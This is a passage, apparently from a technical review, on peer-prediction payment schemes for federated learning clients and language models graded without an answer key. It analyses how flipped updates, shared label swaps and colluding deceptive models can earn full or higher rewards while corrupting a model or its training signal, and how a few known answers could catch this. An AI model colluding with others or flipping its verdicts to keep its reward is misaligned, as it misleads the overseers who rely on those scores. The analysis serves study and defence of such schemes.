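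Witt and colleagues also used AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The condition held for all ten pairs at the second most uneven level, where accuracy was 70.2%, honest clients earned 0.150 and an attacker lost 0.150. It also held for all ten pairs at the more even levels. Witt and colleagues give no such result for the most uneven level.

They also describe a case in which honest work earns nothing. If one client has examples only of class A and another only of class B, the first learns to always answer A and the second to always answer B. Their predictions are then uncorrelated, so both earn zero.

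Passing this test doesn't show that the signs are the right way round. Witt and colleagues write that, with two labels, the condition holds exactly when each client is right more often than wrong. But it also holds when both clients are wrong more often than right, because two reversed signs agree as often as two correct ones. If every client had reversed its update, the server would have estimated the same delta matrices.

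### Experiments with a lone attacker

In the most direct test of flipping, Witt and colleagues had one client reverse the signs of its updates. They compared KFCA with a version of CA that estimates its table from the updates, following Lv and colleagues. Under CA, the attacker kept its full reward while the shared model got worse, but the attacker earned less than the other clients under KFCA.

This result suggests that the CA version estimated a table for each pair. With at least five clients, a pooled table would have made a lone flipper lose money. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of a fixed table over a per-pair one. It doesn't show an advantage over the rule in Liu and Wei's paper, whose table is also fixed.

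Lower pay doesn't keep a reversed update out of the model. In the algorithm that Witt and colleagues give, the server calculates the rewards and then averages all the updates in the usual way. A client that wants to damage the model and is willing to lose the money can still do so, unless the server also uses the scores to exclude suspicious updates or reduce their weight.

Another experiment used data from a circuit board assembly factory. Five clients trained a small network on 672 images to recognise whether a component was correctly assembled or missing. KFCA gave a lower reward to one client with poor data and similar rewards to the other four. No client swapped its labels, so the experiment shows only that the payments can identify weak contributions in a realistic setting.

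The largest tests involved adapters, small sets of extra parameters that clients train while the rest of a language model stays fixed. Witt and colleagues used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one each for general language, finance, medicine and programming. There were 10 or 20 clients, two of which took part in each of ten rounds. The signs of the adapter updates met the categorical condition in every round. The researchers then compared an honest client with clients that misbehaved in various ways:

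| Client's behaviour | Reward when the peer is honest |
|---|---|
| Honest training | about 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Reversing every sign | about −0.37 to −0.46 |
| Sending zeros or random numbers | about 0 |
| Sending an update from earlier rounds | between zero and the honest reward, lower for older updates |
| Replacing a quarter of the values with random ones | about half the honest reward |

The theory predicts this ordering, but some of the numbers don't match it. With two labels, a reversed update should lose exactly what an honest one would earn, so the first two ranges should mirror each other. They don't, perhaps because they summarise different rounds or comparisons. A client that replaces a quarter of its values at random should keep about 75% of its reward when paired with an honest peer. The reported result, near half, is closer to what the formula 2dab gives if both clients do this,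 since 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56.

The old updates are a separate problem. A client that resubmits one does no new training but still earns something, because the update points in roughly the right direction. Like the labellers who sorted images by brightness instead of violence, the client is paid for information that takes little effort to obtain.

Having only two clients per round also weakens the protection against flipping. When an honest client is paired with a flipper, both lose the same amount, so the honest client comes out ahead only over many rounds in which most of its partners are honest.

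### How strict the guarantee is

Witt and colleagues call KFCA "strictly truthful", which they define as honesty earning more than any other pair of strategies. Their main proposition is weaker, because under it two clients can earn as much as honest ones if both apply the same one-to-one swap. Shnayder and colleagues had already proved this weaker property, called strong truthfulness, for the agreement rule under the same condition.

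An appendix acknowledges the tie but argues that it doesn't matter in practice. If fewer than half of the clients adopt a swap, they earn less than honest clients, so a group that starts out honest has no financial reason to move to a shared swap. That is a good argument against attackers who have to recruit others one at a time, but it assumes an honest majority, which the payments don't create. The payments favour whichever convention most clients already follow, so if more than half adopt the swap, honest clients earn less than those who swap.

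When the labellers are programs, a majority can change convention at once. Training normally moves each parameter against the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest. If an update to the clients' shared software dropped a minus sign, they would all start sending reversed changes on the same day. Every client would still earn the full reward while the model got worse. Because no client had deviated from the others, the formula for the gap would not reveal the fault.

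A server with even a small set of labelled examples could detect consistently swapped labels. It could apply the average update to one copy of the model and the reversed average to another, then check which copy makes fewer mistakes on those examples. KFCA's main attraction is that it works without a test set, but its rewards can't show whether the labels are swapped.

### Language models that predict one another

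Language models usually answer in sentences, so two honest answers rarely match word for word. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* deals with this by paying for predictability. Suppose Alice and Bob are now language models answering the same question. A third model, called the expert, scores Alice's answer as follows:

1. The expert estimates how likely Bob's exact answer is without seeing Alice's.
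2. It reads Alice's answer and makes the estimate again.
3. Alice's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

If Alice's answer raises the expert's probability from 10% to 40%, she scores ln(0.40/0.10), or about 1.39. If it misleads the expert into lowering the probability to 5%, she scores −0.69. Each model takes both roles in turn, and the scores add up over all pairs and experts. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the average score is Shannon's mutual information between the two models' answers.

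The first theorem assumes that all the models and experts share the same prior. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any of them more. The second theorem assumes instead that their priors can differ but are drawn from a common population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models and experts.

The theorem can require many models and experts. How many depends on how strongly one answer can predict another and on how much the priors disagree. Suppose each of these can change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7, there are four possible answers, and nobody should be able to gain more than 0.1 by deviating. For the theorem to hold with 95% confidence, there must then be about 1,470 models and as many experts. The main training experiment used four models and one expert, so its results are evidence about the method in practice but don't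 directly test the theorem.

In that experiment, the four models were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller. The researchers collected 37,079 questions on subjects from mathematics to law and hid the answer key from the scoring process. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

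Small experts were often better at exposing deception than large ones. According to the paper, a strong expert can work out the answer itself and so needs Alice's less, while a weak one relies on her answer and does worse if it is misleading. But across 36 pairings of expert and participant models, the share of questions on which the honest answer outscored the deceptive one ranged from 44% to 81%. Scores from an expert with 0.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were correct, while scores from one with 7 billion had a correlation of −0.16.

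### Could all the models swap?

One-to-one swaps count as deception in the formal model behind the theorems. But the first theorem doesn't rule out a swap that all the models share, because the expert can reverse it at equilibrium.

In the experiments, nobody trained the expert to reach an equilibrium, so how a swap affects pay depends on what the expert assumes. Take yes-or-no answers with the running prior. One expert might always assume that the models are honest, while another has learned who flips. The average scores would be:

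| | Both honest | One flips | Both flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert assumes honesty | 0.079 | −0.250 | 0.091 |
| Expert has learned who flips | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

An expert that assumes honesty works like a fixed match table, and one that learns each model's habits works like a table estimated for each pair. Under either expert, models that swap labels in the same way earn at least as much reward as they would by labelling honestly. They earn slightly more if the expert assumes honesty, for the same reason as under the peer truth serum with published frequencies.

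Before the expert in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* predicts Bob's answer, its prompt shows three earlier questions with both models' answers. If Alice consistently said the opposite of Bob in those examples, a capable expert could learn the pattern and give her full credit. A very small expert might miss it, and then she would lose points. The experiments don't test such consistent reversals. The deceptive models are told to write false but convincing answers, and there are many ways to be wrong, so one model's false answer doesn't help much in predicting another's answer.

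Long answers make an exact swap harder. The typical answer was 300 to 1,000 words long and included the reasoning. To keep all the information, a model would need a reversible rule that turns every honest explanation into a false one. For a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, it only has to work out the right answer and then choose a different option by a fixed rule.

Models can still gain from dishonesty that falls short of an exact swap if enough of them behave alike. The researchers varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller expert, each model generally still scored higher by being honest, whatever the others did, though the scores no longer reliably separated honest from deceptive models when three of the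 four were deceptive. The researchers say that their theorems cover only models that deceive alone, and they leave collusion to future research.

### Training on other models' verdicts

A shared swap can do more harm when the reports also serve as a training signal. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), several models judge whether another model's answers are correct. The determinant rule sets the judges' rewards, and their majority vote trains the model that writes the answers.

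Since this rule ignores the sign of the correlation, a judge can flip its verdicts without losing reward. One judge doing so makes the majority verdict less reliable, and if all the judges are accurate but flip their verdicts, the majority verdict is usually wrong. The judges would still receive their full reward, and their verdicts would train the writing model to treat wrong answers as correct.

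Chen and colleagues add a safeguard outside the payment rule by restricting each judge to strategies close to a reference strategy, such as honest reporting. They suggest starting from a model already trained to behave that way. If this keeps a judge leaning even slightly towards honesty, the determinant rule pays it to lean further in that direction. They report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods on standard question sets. These gains are evidence of how well the payments work for judges that start out honest, when a flip is least likely.

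*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) makes the broader claim that, when models are judged without an answer key, any strategic manipulation reduces the mutual information between responses. This is too strong. As Kong and Schoenebeck showed, manipulation can't increase the information, but a one-to-one swap leaves it unchanged.

The paper's experiments couldn't have exposed the exception. They tested whether scores could distinguish pairs of two faithful answers from pairs of one faithful and one problematic answer. The paper's methods ranked the faithful pair higher 64% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A shared swap would make both answers problematic, and the test included no such pairs.

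In practice, these methods may need a few known answers anyway. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* recommends trying several experts on a small set of tasks with an answer key and keeping the one that works best. The same tasks could serve as gold questions for the models being scored. Models need less testing than people, because copies of one model with the same instructions will usually follow the same convention, so testing one copy usually covers the rest. The test has to use the same answer format as the real work, since a model that explains its answers correctly in sentences may still have learned to swap 0 and 1.
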